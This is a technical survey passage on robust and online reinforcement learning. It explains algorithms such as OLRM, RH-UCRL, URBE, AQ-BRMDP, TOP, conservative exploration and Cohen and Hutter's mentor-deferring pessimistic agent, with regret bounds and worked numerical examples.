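Lim and colleagues' algorithm, OLRM, keeps a list, initially empty, of the state-action pairs it treats as adversarial. For pairs on the list, the algorithm plans with the worst distribution in U. For all other pairs, it uses the observed frequencies and adds a bonus that shrinks with the square root of the number of trials. It follows the resulting policy until it has doubled the number of trials of some pair or a pair fails a test. A pair that fails joins the list permanently. In either case, the algorithm then plans again.

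As the agent learns, its uncertainty about most pairs narrows, but for those that fail it widens from a band around the observed frequencies to the whole of U.

A simple test of this kind needs only Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose an action succeeds in 90 of its first 100 trials and in 10 of the next 100. The 95% confidence interval for 100 trials has a half-width of about 0.136, so the interval for the success probability is 0.764 to 1 in the first hundred trials and 0 to 0.236 in the next hundred. No single probability lies in both intervals. Bad luck is an implausible explanation, because the intervals would not overlap even if the agent widened them until each had only a one-in-a-trillion chance of missing a constant probability.

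An agent that pooled all 200 trials would miss the change. Its interval would run from 0.404 to 0.596, so even a pessimistic agent would prefer this action to a sure reward of 0.4, although the action has recently averaged a reward of 0.1. If the agent instead runs the test and U allows any probability from 0.05 to 0.95, it will value the action at 0.05 from then on.

The test detects a change but doesn't identify the cause. A part that broke once, after the hundredth trial, would produce the same record as an adversary. An agent that put the action on a permanent list would keep avoiding it forever, even after someone repaired the part and the caution became unnecessary.

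OLRM's own test compares values instead of success rates. Each time the agent tries a pair, the algorithm subtracts the value of the state it reached from the value it had predicted. The pair fails if these shortfalls, added up over n trials, exceed

5T √(nS log(4SATτ²/δ)),

where T is the length of an episode, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, τ is the number of steps so far and δ is the permitted failure probability. Results that are better than predicted never count against a pair. An action that went from 10 successes in a hundred to 90 would fail the interval test but not this one.

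The threshold is so high that in a problem with three states, two actions, two-step episodes and δ = 0.05, no pair can fail the test in its first 1,600 trials, however bad the results. The 90-then-10 record would pass easily. But if the action kept failing, the observed frequency would fall towards 0.1, and the agent would eventually drop the action without the test.

### What the agent is guaranteed

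Lim and colleagues measure regret against the policy with the best worst-case performance, chosen by someone who knows which pairs are adversarial and the true probabilities of all the others. After m episodes, OLRM's regret is at most about S T^(3/2) √(Am), ignoring logarithmic factors, with probability at least 1 − δ. UCRL2 has the same bound when every pair is random.

The proof starts from the fact that, with high probability, the agent always predicts at least as much reward as the benchmark policy guarantees. Regret is therefore at most the gap between predicted and actual rewards. For random pairs, this gap closes as the bonus shrinks. For adversarial pairs not yet on the list, the test limits the total shortfall. Once a pair is on the list, its predicted value is already the worst case.

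The guarantee requires U to contain everything the adversary can do. It also limits only the total loss, so it would not suit a vehicle that a single bad outcome could destroy. Learning does not help if every pair is adversarial. *Online Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games* (2017) points out that the worst case is then already known, so only planning remains.

Lim and colleagues tested a version of the algorithm on the three routes over several million steps, with the adversary turning hostile partway through. UCRL2 earned less than the best worst-case policy. Their algorithm earned more than that policy because it profited from the good regions before the adversary turned hostile. An agent that treated every pair as adversarial did poorly. The paper shows the totals only in a plot, and the researchers designed the example to make UCRL2 fail.

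Later researchers have used a more demanding benchmark, the policy that would have earned the most reward against the adversary's actual choices. *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (2023) proves a regret bound of √T plus a measure of how adversarial the transitions were, where T is the number of episodes. If even a single step is adversarial in every episode, that measure can grow as fast as T, and the bound then gives no useful guarantee.

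*Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) gives an algorithm for problems where the adversary controls only certain steps of each episode. Its regret grows as the square root of the number of episodes, multiplied by a factor that is exponential only in the number of adversarial steps. With ten states, two actions and ten-step episodes, this factor is about 2,000 for one adversarial step, ignoring constants. If all ten steps are adversarial, the best achievable factor is about 3 million.

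These figures assume that the agent knows which steps are adversarial. If it knows only how many there are, Schlisselberg and colleagues have it run one copy of the algorithm for each possible combination of adversarial steps and learn which copy to follow. Regret then grows as the number of episodes to the power 2/3, and they doubt that this rate is the best possible.

### Ignorance and deliberate protection

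OLRM handles problems in which some state-action pairs are random and others are adversarial. Robust reinforcement learning more often deals with two kinds of uncertainty about the same pair. One is ignorance of the training environment, which data reduce. The other is a margin that the designer deliberately keeps in case conditions differ later.

The risky option from the opening example pays 0.6 on average in training, against a sure 0.5. Suppose the designer wants protection against a later fall in that average, of 0.05 in one case and 0.15 in another. An agent can subtract the margin for later changes and still be either pessimistic or optimistic about what it doesn't know. The table assumes that the sample mean stays at 0.6:

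| Trials | Half-width from lack of data | Margin 0.05, pessimistic about ignorance | Margin 0.05, optimistic about ignorance | Margin 0.15, pessimistic about ignorance | Margin 0.15, optimistic about ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The agent that is optimistic about its ignorance tries the risky option in both cases. It keeps choosing that option when the margin is smaller, but when the margin is larger it switches permanently to the safe option after about 740 trials, which is the right choice given the protection the designer asked for. The agent that is pessimistic about both would never start collecting the data.

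### Exploring with a training adversary

*Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Curi, Bogunovic and Krause, 2021) uses this combination in RH-UCRL, an algorithm for robots. The next state is f(s, a, ā) plus noise, where a is the agent's action and ā is the adversary's, such as a push or a change in the robot's mass. The designer decides which actions the adversary may take, and this part of the uncertainty never shrinks. The function f is unknown, but a statistical model predicts it within an error band that narrows as data arrive.

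Before each episode, the algorithm chooses the agent's policy that does best against the most damaging adversary, assuming that f takes the most favourable values inside the band. It then chooses the adversary's policy that would hurt this agent most if f took the least favourable values. It runs both policies on the real system and updates the model with the results. At the end of training, it returns the policy from the episode with the highest pessimistic value, so it uses optimism to guide data collection but not to choose the robot's final policy.

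The adversary has to explore too. In one experiment, the task was to balance a pendulum of uncertain mass, and a variant of the algorithm had the adversary choose whatever looked most harmful under the current average prediction. This adversary quickly settled on a small mass and never tried another, so the agent learned to handle only that mass and performed poorly with others.

Curi and colleagues prove that regret, measured in worst-case performance, grows more slowly than the number of episodes for common types of model. But their bound contains a constant raised to the power of the episode's length. If every smoothness constant in the proof equals 1, this factor is about 250 million for a ten-step episode, so the theorem doesn't give a usable estimate of training time.

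They tested RH-UCRL on six simulated robots. After 200 training episodes, they froze each agent's policy and trained a new adversary against it for another 200. RH-UCRL generally had the best worst-case results, though the paper reports these mostly in plots. On the task of keeping a pendulum upright, it was the only method to find a policy that withstood the new adversary. Two older robust methods did poorly even after 1,000 training episodes. The method requires a designer who can apply the adversary's actions during training, for example by testing a car's brakes on different surfaces.

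*Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) adds a requirement that each policy's safety score stay above a limit b whatever the adversary does. The usual method of adding a weighted safety score to the reward fails here because the adversary that most reduces the reward may not be the one that most reduces safety. Ganguly and colleagues instead subtract a large penalty from the reward only when the safety score falls below b. If some adversary can push a policy below the limit, the penalty makes that attack the most damaging one. Otherwise, the penalty is always zero and the adversary can only attack the reward.

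While it trains, their agent is optimistic about safety as well as reward, so it may break the limit. Hutchinson and colleagues' controller is pessimistic about safety. The total violations of their agent are proven to grow more slowly than the number of episodes, but this total includes only violations against the adversaries that the algorithm actually played, which may not be the worst ones.

In simulation, the algorithm learned to balance a pole on a cart, reaching a reward close to the maximum of 500 after about 4,000 episodes. It kept the cost, which measured the cart's distance from the centre, below a limit of 30. RH-UCRL persistently exceeded this limit after about 1,000 episodes. On a pendulum task, RH-UCRL earned more reward but remained unsafe. The comparison shows the effect of the penalty, but RH-UCRL optimises only reward and does not take the limit into account.

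### A set that moves but does not shrink

In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Derman, Mann and colleagues (2019) learn where to center the uncertainty set rather than how large to make it. Their algorithm, URBE, starts with a prior over the transition probabilities and updates it after each observation. The set contains every distribution within a fixed distance of the current average prediction.

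Suppose URBE starts with a uniform prior for the action that succeeded in 90 of its first 100 trials and 10 of the next 100, and the fixed distance allows the success probability to differ by 0.1 from the prediction. The set runs from 0.4 to 0.6 before any trial, from 0.79 to 0.99 after 100 trials, and from 0.4 to 0.6 again after 200. Its width is always 0.2, so it doesn't reflect how much the agent knows. Derman and colleagues kept the distance fixed because recalculating it as the data change would be computationally difficult.

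URBE accounts for the agent's ignorance separately. It estimates how uncertain each worst-case value is, using an equation that carries uncertainty back from later steps as the Bellman equation carries back reward. Each state-action pair contributes uncertainty in inverse proportion to the number of times the agent has visited it. The agent adds a random amount, scaled to this uncertainty, to each action's worst-case value and takes the action with the highest total. It therefore experiments less as it learns, but the margin around its predictions stays the same.

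For larger problems, Derman and colleagues replaced the moving set with a fixed list of models. A neural network learned from experience both the worst-case values over that list and the uncertainty that scales the random amounts. They trained this version to drive a simulated rover across a 10 × 10 grid, where each move towards the goal had a 0.005 probability of ending the trip in failure. The list contained 15 failure probabilities drawn between 0 and 1. If the draws were uniform, the largest would average 0.94, so an agent planning for it had little reason to set out. An ordinary robust agent never reached the goal. The new agent reached it, and performed better at higher failure rates than a similar agent without robustness.

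In another test, the researchers lengthened the pole on a simulated cart from 0.75 to 1.25 during training. The new agent regained its earlier performance, while the ordinary robust agent did not. Because the new agent's set was fixed in both tests, its advantage must have come from better exploration. Only a small test with seven states used the moving set, and in that test URBE earned more reward than its non-robust counterpart as the chance of success changed between 0.001 and 0.9.

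### States that training never reaches

Even a well-designed explorer can't learn about a state that never occurs in training. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, proved that this makes some robust problems unlearnable. Their agent can interact only with the training environment, but it needs a single policy for all environments within a distance ρ of that one. Distance is measured by total variation, the largest amount of probability that would have to move from some next states to others. For any algorithm, there is a problem on which regret, measured in worst-case value, grows at least in proportion to ρHK, where H is the episode length and K is the number of episodes.

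For example, a robot always starts its 100-step training episodes in a room where it earns a reward of 1 per step. The designer wants protection against a 10% chance that it will later start in a second room, where one of two buttons earns 0.5 per step and the other earns nothing. The worst-case value is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50 = 95 if the robot picks the right button and 90 if it picks the wrong one. Training never puts the robot in the second room, so the robot can only guess which button is right, and it loses an average of 2.5 per episode however long it trains.

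Dong and colleagues had earlier claimed regret of √K for a problem of this kind, but Lu, Zhong and colleagues say the proof contains an essential error. Wang and Zou's algorithm avoided the difficulty by assuming the agent already had a policy that explored well enough.

Learning becomes possible if the problem contains a state from which even the best policy can earn nothing in the worst case. The reason is visible in a formula for the worst-case expected value of the next state, V:

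max over η from 0 to H of [ η − E(η − V)₊ − ρ(η − min V)₊ ].

Here (x)₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and E is the average in the training environment. The lowest value of any state, min V, is the only quantity that the agent may be unable to estimate from training data. In the example, the formula gives 100 − 0.1 × (100 − min V), which is 95 if the second room is worth 50 and 90 if it is worth nothing. If the agent knows that min V is zero, it can estimate the rest of the formula from training data. Assuming that min V is zero suits problems in which a robot earns nothing more after it crashes, but the assumption would be false in the two-room example, where the right button saves half the reward.

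Under this assumption, Lu, Zhong and colleagues' algorithm has regret proportional to √K. It finds a policy within ε of the best worst-case value after about min(H, 1/ρ) × H²SA/ε² episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. When ρ is zero, this matches the best possible rate for ordinary reinforcement learning. With 100-step episodes and ρ at 0.1, the robust problem needs about a tenth as many episodes as the ordinary one. It is easier to learn because an adversary that can divert the agent at every step reduces the differences in value between states, so the agent needs less precise estimates.

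A designer can also choose a set that excludes unseen states. If the set limits each transition's probability to a fixed multiple of its probability in training, a transition that never happens in training can't happen later either. Lu, Zhong and colleagues show that their algorithm can learn efficiently with such a set without the extra assumption, but the robot then has no protection against starting in the second room. A designer who wants that protection can use a simulator that can place the robot in any state, which removes the obstacle by letting the robot try both buttons.

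## Moving from pessimism to optimism as data accumulate

From the first training episode, Curi and colleagues' RH-UCRL is optimistic about what it does not yet know, which suits a simulator or a test track. But when an agent learns while doing its real task, its early mistakes have consequences. *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (Song, Wang and Zhou, 2026) therefore has the agent start out pessimistic about what it does not know and become optimistic as it gathers data. The method is meant for problems such as public health programmes and inventory systems, where trial and error can be harmful or expensive.

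### Judging actions at a quantile

The agent knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities. For each state-action pair, it has a posterior, a probability distribution over what those transition probabilities might be. It starts by counting every possible next state once, then adds one to the relevant count after each transition it observes. Each candidate set of probabilities gives the next state a different expected value. The agent ranks these expected values and plans with the one at a chosen quantile α:

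V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × (α-quantile of Σ P(s′) V(s′)) ],

where P varies over the posterior for that pair and γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. The 0.1 quantile amounts to a worst case that leaves out the worst 10% of models for each pair. Quantiles below 0.5 make the agent pessimistic and quantiles above 0.5 make it optimistic.

Suppose the risky option from the opening example pays 1 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise, and that the results match this average:

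| Trials | Value at quantile 0.1 | Value at quantile 0.5 | Value at quantile 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 25 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 400 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 1,600 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

Each time the number of trials quadruples, the gap between the pessimist and the optimist halves. Song and colleagues prove a general version for a fixed policy. After N observations, the choice of quantile shifts the expected value of the next state by an average of about

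z × √(Var / (nN)).

Here z is the standard normal quantile at α (−1.28 when α = 0.1), Var is the true variance of the next state's value, and n is the share of the observations that come from this pair. At any fixed α, the bias therefore shrinks as 1/√N, so the agent becomes less cautious without needing a schedule.

A low quantile also gives a performance guarantee, though it can be weak. If a policy's value is calculated using quantile q for every pair, its true value is at least that high in all S states with posterior probability at least (1 − q)^S. With 16 states, guaranteeing a probability of 90% requires a quantile of about 0.007. A quantile of 0.2 guarantees a probability of only 2.8%, although the actual probability may be much higher because errors in different states can offset each other.

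### Why the agent still needs a schedule

Early pessimism can prevent a large loss. In one of Song and colleagues' examples, a safe action earns a steady reward, and a risky one leads permanently to either a good state or a bad one. Suppose the safe action earns 0.5 per step, the good state earns 1, the bad state loses 1, and the agent is 80% sure that the risky action leads to the good state. With a discount factor of 0.9, the risky action is worth 5.4 on average and the safe one 5. An agent that plans with the average takes the risky action, and has a 20% chance of ending up 14 worse off than with the safe one. An agent at quantile 0.2 takes the safe action and gives up at most 4.

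A second example shows what goes wrong if the agent never changes its quantile. The bad state now earns nothing instead of losing 1, and the agent can run a test that reveals where the risky action leads. The test earns nothing for one step and leaves the safe action available afterwards. Staying safe is worth 5, while testing is worth 4.5 if the risky action turns out to be bad and 8.1 if it turns out to be good. An agent fixed at quantile 0.2 never runs the test, because it values the risky action at its bad outcome and ignores what it could learn from testing. Its belief stays at 80%, and its regret grows in proportion to time.

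The 1/√N result doesn't help here because it assumes that every pair the policy uses keeps receiving a share of the data. The agent doesn't become less cautious about an action it never takes. In this example, the agent would run the test as soon as its quantile rose above 0.2.

### How the schedule works

Song and colleagues' algorithm, AQ-BRMDP, divides the run into pseudo-episodes of random length. After each step, the agent continues with its current plan with probability γ. Otherwise it updates its posterior, sets new quantiles and plans again. With γ at 0.9, a pseudo-episode lasts ten steps on average. In pseudo-episode k, the quantile for a pair is

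α = max(1 − δ × r × g, floor), with g = ln(2k)/√k.

The designer chooses the floor, which is the lowest quantile allowed, and δ, which sets how strongly the schedule favours caution. The relative visit count r is the pair's number of visits divided by the average over all pairs, with an untried pair counted as visited once. With a floor of 0.2, the quantiles are:

| Pseudo-episode | δ = 1, average visits | δ = 1, a tenth of average visits | δ = 10, average visits | δ = 10, a tenth of average visits |
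|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The agent becomes optimistic first about the pairs it has tried least. This draws it towards missing data, but also makes it least cautious about the pairs it knows least about. Suppose an agent choosing between the safe and risky options has never tried the risky one, and each pseudo-episode lasts exactly ten steps. Before any trial, the risky option's value equals its quantile, so the agent tries it once the quantile passes 0.5. This happens after ten safe choices when δ is 1, and after fifty when δ is 10. The schedule ends the pessimist's trap quickly, but it would protect the agent just as briefly from an untried action that was dangerous.

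Earlier methods for online robust learning often add a bonus for rarely tried actions, which is largest at the start. Song and colleagues point out that this bonus can outweigh the robust part of the estimate when data are scarcest. Their schedule avoids this only if δ is large enough to keep early quantiles low.

### The two regret bounds

Song and colleagues prove two bounds on regret after T steps, both of which grow as √T. The first measures regret against the best policy for the true environment. With S states and A actions, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this regret is at most

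γ√(SAT ln(e/(1 − floor)))/(1 − γ)² + δSA√T/(1 − γ)² + SA/(1 − γ)³.

The second benchmark is the best value a policy could have if the agent judged it at the floor quantile under its current posterior. This benchmark moves as the agent learns. Regret against it is at most

γ√(SAT ln(1/min(floor, 1 − floor)))/(1 − γ)² + SA/(1 − γ)³.

Both bounds require T to be at least S²A. They are Bayesian, meaning they average over environments drawn from the agent's prior, so regret in a particular environment can be higher. Like OLRM's bound, they limit only total loss, which Steier considers a poor measure when mistakes are as serious as in a clinical trial.

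The middle term of the first bound is the loss due to early caution. Setting δ to 1/√(SA) reduces this term to the usual rate for Bayesian methods, and Song and colleagues suggest this value when early robustness isn't a priority. With 16 states and 4 actions, δ would be 0.125. The quantile for a state-action pair with an average number of visits would then never fall below 0.87, so the agent would be optimistic about such pairs from the start.

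In the paper's experiments with 16 states, δ was 10, which makes the middle term 80 times as large. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.8, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bound stays above the largest possible regret for about 10 million steps, while the experiments lasted 4,500 steps.

### Tests on a river, a frozen lake and a continuous map

The main baseline in the experiments was Continuing PSRL, a form of Thompson sampling that draws a new model from the posterior at the start of each pseudo-episode. The other baselines were agents with fixed quantiles of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Song and colleagues ran each method 100 times and used a floor of 0.2. They report the main comparisons only as plots.

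RiverSwim tests exploration on a chain of 6 or 10 states. The agent starts at one end, where it can collect a reward of 0.005, and a much better reward lies at the far end. AQ-BRMDP had lower regret than Continuing PSRL on both chains and reached the far end sooner. The agent with its quantile fixed at 0.1 stayed near the start on the shorter chain. All three fixed-quantile agents did so on the longer chain, where their regret grew roughly in proportion to time.

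FrozenLake, a slippery 4 × 4 grid with a reward at one corner, tested the agents where mistakes take a long time to undo. An agent that falls into a hole needs five attempts on average to get out. The researchers added a shortcut that leads into a hole with probability 0.7 in one version and 0.9 in the other. AQ-BRMDP again had lower regret than Continuing PSRL against both benchmarks. The fixed-quantile agents also had lower regret than Continuing PSRL against the true optimum, because Continuing PSRL relies on a single sampled model, which can make the shortcut look safer than it is. Quantile 0.3 generally did better than 0.5, but 0.1 sometimes did worse than 0.3, so too much caution could hurt performance even when mistakes were hard to undo.

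At regular intervals, the researchers also calculated the value that each agent's current policy would exceed with 90% probability under that agent's own posterior. AQ-BRMDP generally scored highest. An agent can score higher because it has a better policy or a narrower posterior, so this measure doesn't isolate the effect of caution.

The comparisons don't show how much the schedule itself contributes. None of the fixed-quantile agents was optimistic, so a constant quantile of 0.9 might have done as well on RiverSwim. With the chosen δ (5 on the shorter chain and 10 elsewhere), pairs with an average number of visits stayed at the floor throughout. By the end of the FrozenLake runs, after about 900 pseudo-episodes, only pairs with less than a fifth of the average visits had a quantile above 0.5. The experiments therefore tested optimism about rarely visited pairs much more than a general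 shift from pessimism to optimism.

On FrozenLake without the shortcut, the choice of δ made little difference to final regret, which was 297 with δ = 5, 291 with δ = 10 and 288 with δ = 15. More caution (a larger δ) slightly lowered regret, whereas the middle term of the bound rises with δ.

The third environment was a continuous version of FrozenLake in which a neural network estimated the values. The schedule used the spread of those values across the posterior instead of visit counts. AQ-BRMDP had lower regret than Continuing PSRL, the only baseline, but took 21.2 minutes per run, compared with 5.5 for PSRL. The simulator reported to the agent how each move had slipped and how far it had gone, which a real robot might have to infer.

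### Errors of estimation and unsafe states

Song and colleagues distinguish their aim from safe exploration, which deals with actions that are dangerous in the true environment. Their agent guards against acting on a poor estimate, a risk that diminishes as data accumulate. Once the agent has taken the shortcut thousands of times, the shortcut's value is almost the same at every quantile. If that path still has the higher expected value, the agent takes it, however often it leads into a hole. The method doesn't limit how many times the agent may enter an unsafe state, and the schedule eventually encourages the agent to try actions whose results it can't yet predict.

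The method also assumes that the transition probabilities never change. The action in the previous section succeeded in 90 of its first 100 trials and 10 of the next 100. After all 200 trials, even the estimate at quantile 0.2 is 0.47, well above the recent success rate of 0.10.

### Letting recent returns choose the attitude

*Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2021) presents TOP, a method that chooses between optimism and pessimism based on the agent's results, whereas a schedule fixes the direction of change in advance. TOP applies to actor-critic algorithms, in which one neural network (the actor) chooses actions and others (the critics) estimate the reward that will follow. Critics tend to overestimate this reward, so many algorithms use the lower of two estimates. This stabilises learning but can discourage exploration.

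TOP averages two critics' estimates and adds β times a measure of their disagreement. If the critics estimate 10 and 12, the average is 11 and the disagreement is 1.41. The agent uses 11 when β is 0 and 9.6 when β is −1. Moskovitz and colleagues call β = 0 optimistic because the average tends to be too high. At the start of each episode, a bandit algorithm, which learns from experience which option gives the most reward, picks one of the two settings. If the total reward is higher than in the previous episode, the algorithm becomes more likely to pick that setting again.

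The critics also learn the whole distribution of future rewards instead of only its average. These are average scores over ten runs of a million steps on four simulated robots:

| Task | Full TOP | Bandit only | Reward distributions only | TD3, which uses the lower critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 13,144 | 12,477 | 11,170 | 9,566 |
| Hopper | 3,688 | 3,458 | 3,392 | 3,390 |
| Ant | 6,336 | 6,096 | 5,642 | 4,242 |
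| Humanoid | 5,899 | 5,445 | 5,003 | 5,386 |

The bandit alone accounted for about four-fifths of the improvement over TD3 on HalfCheetah but less than a quarter on Hopper. In a separate comparison, TOP did about as well as the better fixed setting on each task, which was optimism on HalfCheetah and pessimism on Hopper.

Moskovitz and colleagues also claim the best results to date on five of six tasks in which the agent sees only images. Their figures support this after 500,000 steps, but after 100,000 steps TOP led the other groups' methods on only one task.

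The agents became more optimistic over time on Humanoid and more pessimistic on Hopper. On Ant, they became more pessimistic until about halfway through training, then more optimistic. These results are evidence against using a single schedule for every task, although pessimism has a different purpose here. It corrects the critics' bias, and a simulated robot that falls over loses only reward. The bandit can become more cautious only after poor returns, so it offers no protection against a first serious mistake.

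The designer still has to choose the available values of β. *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Cetin and Celiktutan, 2021) removes this restriction by learning the size of the pessimistic penalty alongside the critic, to cancel the bias throughout training. On Humanoid, a version of the method reached a score of 5,000 in under 100,000 steps, more than nine times as fast as the algorithm it modified.

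### Staying close to a known baseline

To limit losses while the agent learns, *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) requires that its performance never fall significantly below that of a known baseline policy. The agent follows the policy proposed by an ordinary learning algorithm, such as an optimistic one, only if its past rewards and the policy's estimated performance guarantee that it will still meet this constraint. Otherwise it follows the baseline.

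In the safe-or-risky example, let the safe option be the baseline and suppose that the agent's expected total must stay above 90% of the baseline's. Each safe choice then earns 0.05 more than the constraint requires. A first trial of the risky option might earn nothing, which would leave the agent 0.45 short, so it takes nine safe choices to offset one trial. Later trials require fewer safe choices as the lower end of the agent's confidence interval rises. If the sample mean stays at 0.6 and the agent uses the single-look Hoeffding interval, about 65 safe choices offset all the exploration it needs. After 82 trials, the interval's lower end passes 0.45 and further trials require no more safe choices.

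The constraint has to apply to expected rewards. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* points out that even the best policy can fall below the baseline through bad luck, so no algorithm could guarantee that the rewards it actually receives stay above the baseline. Because actions also change the state, an experiment may leave the agent in a state where even the baseline policy performs badly, so before departing from the baseline the agent has to allow for the reward it could lose while recovering.

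Other work changes how often the constraint applies. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) includes a version that checks it only at set times, as a manager might review a recommender system every few days. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) requires every episode to meet it. The agent then can't carry slack from early episodes into later ones, but it can still use slack within an episode. If an episode consists of ten choices and the agent may lose 10%, nine safe choices leave room for one risky trial.

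*Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) examines whether an agent can meet such a constraint without building a model of the environment. As its title indicates, it uses data collected by other policies to estimate how well a policy would perform. It also distinguishes conservative exploration, which restricts only the learning process, from constrained Markov decision processes, which restrict the final policy. The conservative constraint therefore no longer limits the agent once it can show that a new policy beats the baseline.

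## An agent that asks a mentor less and less

A constraint based on a known baseline limits an agent's total loss, but the agent still runs its own experiments. If one experiment could do permanent harm, someone else has to show the agent what is safe. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that plans for the worst case and can hand any decision to a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent asks the mentor less and less often, yet eventually performs at least as well as the mentor.

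### Choosing the models and calling the mentor

The agent starts with a countable list of world-models, each with a prior probability. A world-model predicts the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far, so the agent doesn't have to assume that situations repeat. After each step, the agent updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then adds models to its uncertainty set, from most to least probable, until their total probability exceeds a chosen threshold β. It picks the plan with the best worst case among the models in this set.

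In this example, a plan's value is its discounted future reward on a scale from 0 to 1:

| World-model | Agent's belief | Value of the usual plan | Value of a new plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| B | 25% | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| C | 12% | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| D | 3% | 0.5 | 0 |

With β at 95%, the set contains A, B and C. The new plan is worth at least 0.55, so the agent adopts it. With β at 98%, the set also contains D, and the agent keeps to the usual plan.

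To decide whether to call the mentor, the agent draws one world-model at random according to its beliefs and one policy from a list of ways the mentor might behave. It then calculates the value of that policy in that world-model. If this value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, the mentor chooses the next action. The mentor also chooses whenever the agent's worst-case value is zero.

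Suppose β is 98%, the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that the mentor would follow the new plan, and the margin is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. If the agent draws model A and a mentor who follows the new plan, the difference is 0.2, so it asks with probability 10%. Averaged over all possible draws, it asks on about 1.5% of steps.

### Why the calls die out

In the example, either answer from the mentor reduces the need for further calls. If the mentor keeps to the usual plan, the agent stops expecting anything better from asking. If the mentor follows the new plan and earns a reward, D is false. The agent then adopts the new plan and learns from its own experience which of the other models is right.

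The general proof has a similar structure. Cohen and Hutter first show that all the models in the set eventually agree with the true model about the results of the agent's own behaviour, so the agent's worst-case value approaches its true value. If some plausible combination of world-model and mentor policy kept predicting a higher value, the agent would keep drawing that combination and calling the mentor, whose actions would show whether the prediction was right. The agent would then either come to include the higher value in its own plan or stop believing the prediction.

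Let V be the true value of the agent's pessimistic plan at a given step, Vᵐ the true value of following the mentor from the same point, and θ the probability of calling the mentor. With probability 1, as time goes on:

- the lower limit of V − Vᵐ is at least 0;
- θ approaches 0.

Neither result bounds how long this takes. Cohen and Hutter note that regret bounds are impossible in fully general environments because some mistakes are traps. The second result also allows the number of calls to grow forever. If θ fell as 1/√t, for example, the agent would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps and keep asking after that.

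The first result compares the agent with the mentor starting from whatever situation the agent has reached. If the agent has already wrecked a machine, the mentor in the comparison also starts with a wrecked machine. Protecting against such mistakes requires a separate theorem.

### A bound on causing something unprecedented

Let μ be the true world-model and E an event that has never happened. Let μ_E be a model that agrees with μ until E happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability at least

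1 − (1 − β)/(c_E w(μ)),

the agent never causes E for the first time by its own choice of action. Here w(μ) is the prior probability of the true model, and c_E is the prior probability of μ_E divided by that of μ. The denominator is therefore just the prior probability of μ_E.

The proof relies on μ and μ_E fitting the data equally well until E happens, which keeps the ratio of their probabilities at c_E. The models outside the set have a total probability below 1 − β, so μ_E must be in the set whenever its own probability is above 1 − β. While μ_E is in the set, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then prefers another action or, if every plan has a worst-case value of zero, calls the mentor. Unlucky data could still reduce the agent's belief in μ, and with it μ_E, but the chance that belief in μ, the true model, ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at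 most 1/c.

In the example, let A be the true model, so that D is μ_E for the event "someone tries the new plan". Data from the usual plan could rule out B and C if they mispredicted other things, but could never rule out D. If B and C were ruled out, D's probability would rise from 3% to 4.8%. With β at 96%, this would move D from outside the set to inside it. If the mentor were in charge during that time, what the agent learned would make it switch from accepting the new plan to refusing it.

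The guarantee requires much more pessimism than this. With β at 98%, the formula allows a 67% chance that the agent causes the event. Reducing this to 1% requires a β of 99.97%, or 99.999999% if μ_E had a prior probability of one in a million. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the agent begins with a stronger belief in the true model, but this can't change c_E. If c_E is 1/1,000, even an agent that has ruled out nearly every other model needs a β of about 99.999% for the same 1% risk.

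The designer doesn't have to describe E or know that it is dangerous. A single bound also holds simultaneously for every event whose c_E is at least as large. But the list of models must contain the true one and the corresponding μ_E, and the rewards the agent receives must stay above some fixed positive number. Cohen and Hutter include every world-model that a program can simulate within certain limits on time and memory. This covers events that a program can detect within related limits. If the true model is missing, Bayesian beliefs can converge to a wrong one, and neither theorem applies.

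A pessimistic agent doesn't just imitate its mentor. Suppose the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns 1 and tails 0.5. Cohen and Hutter prove that, for any β, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. An observer looking for a bias towards heads will therefore eventually become 99% certain that there is one. According to the safety theorem, a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to make the choice that first pushes the observer past 99%, so one of the mentor's flips must usually do it. The theorem restricts only who takes the last step towards an event, so the agent can still bring the event very close.

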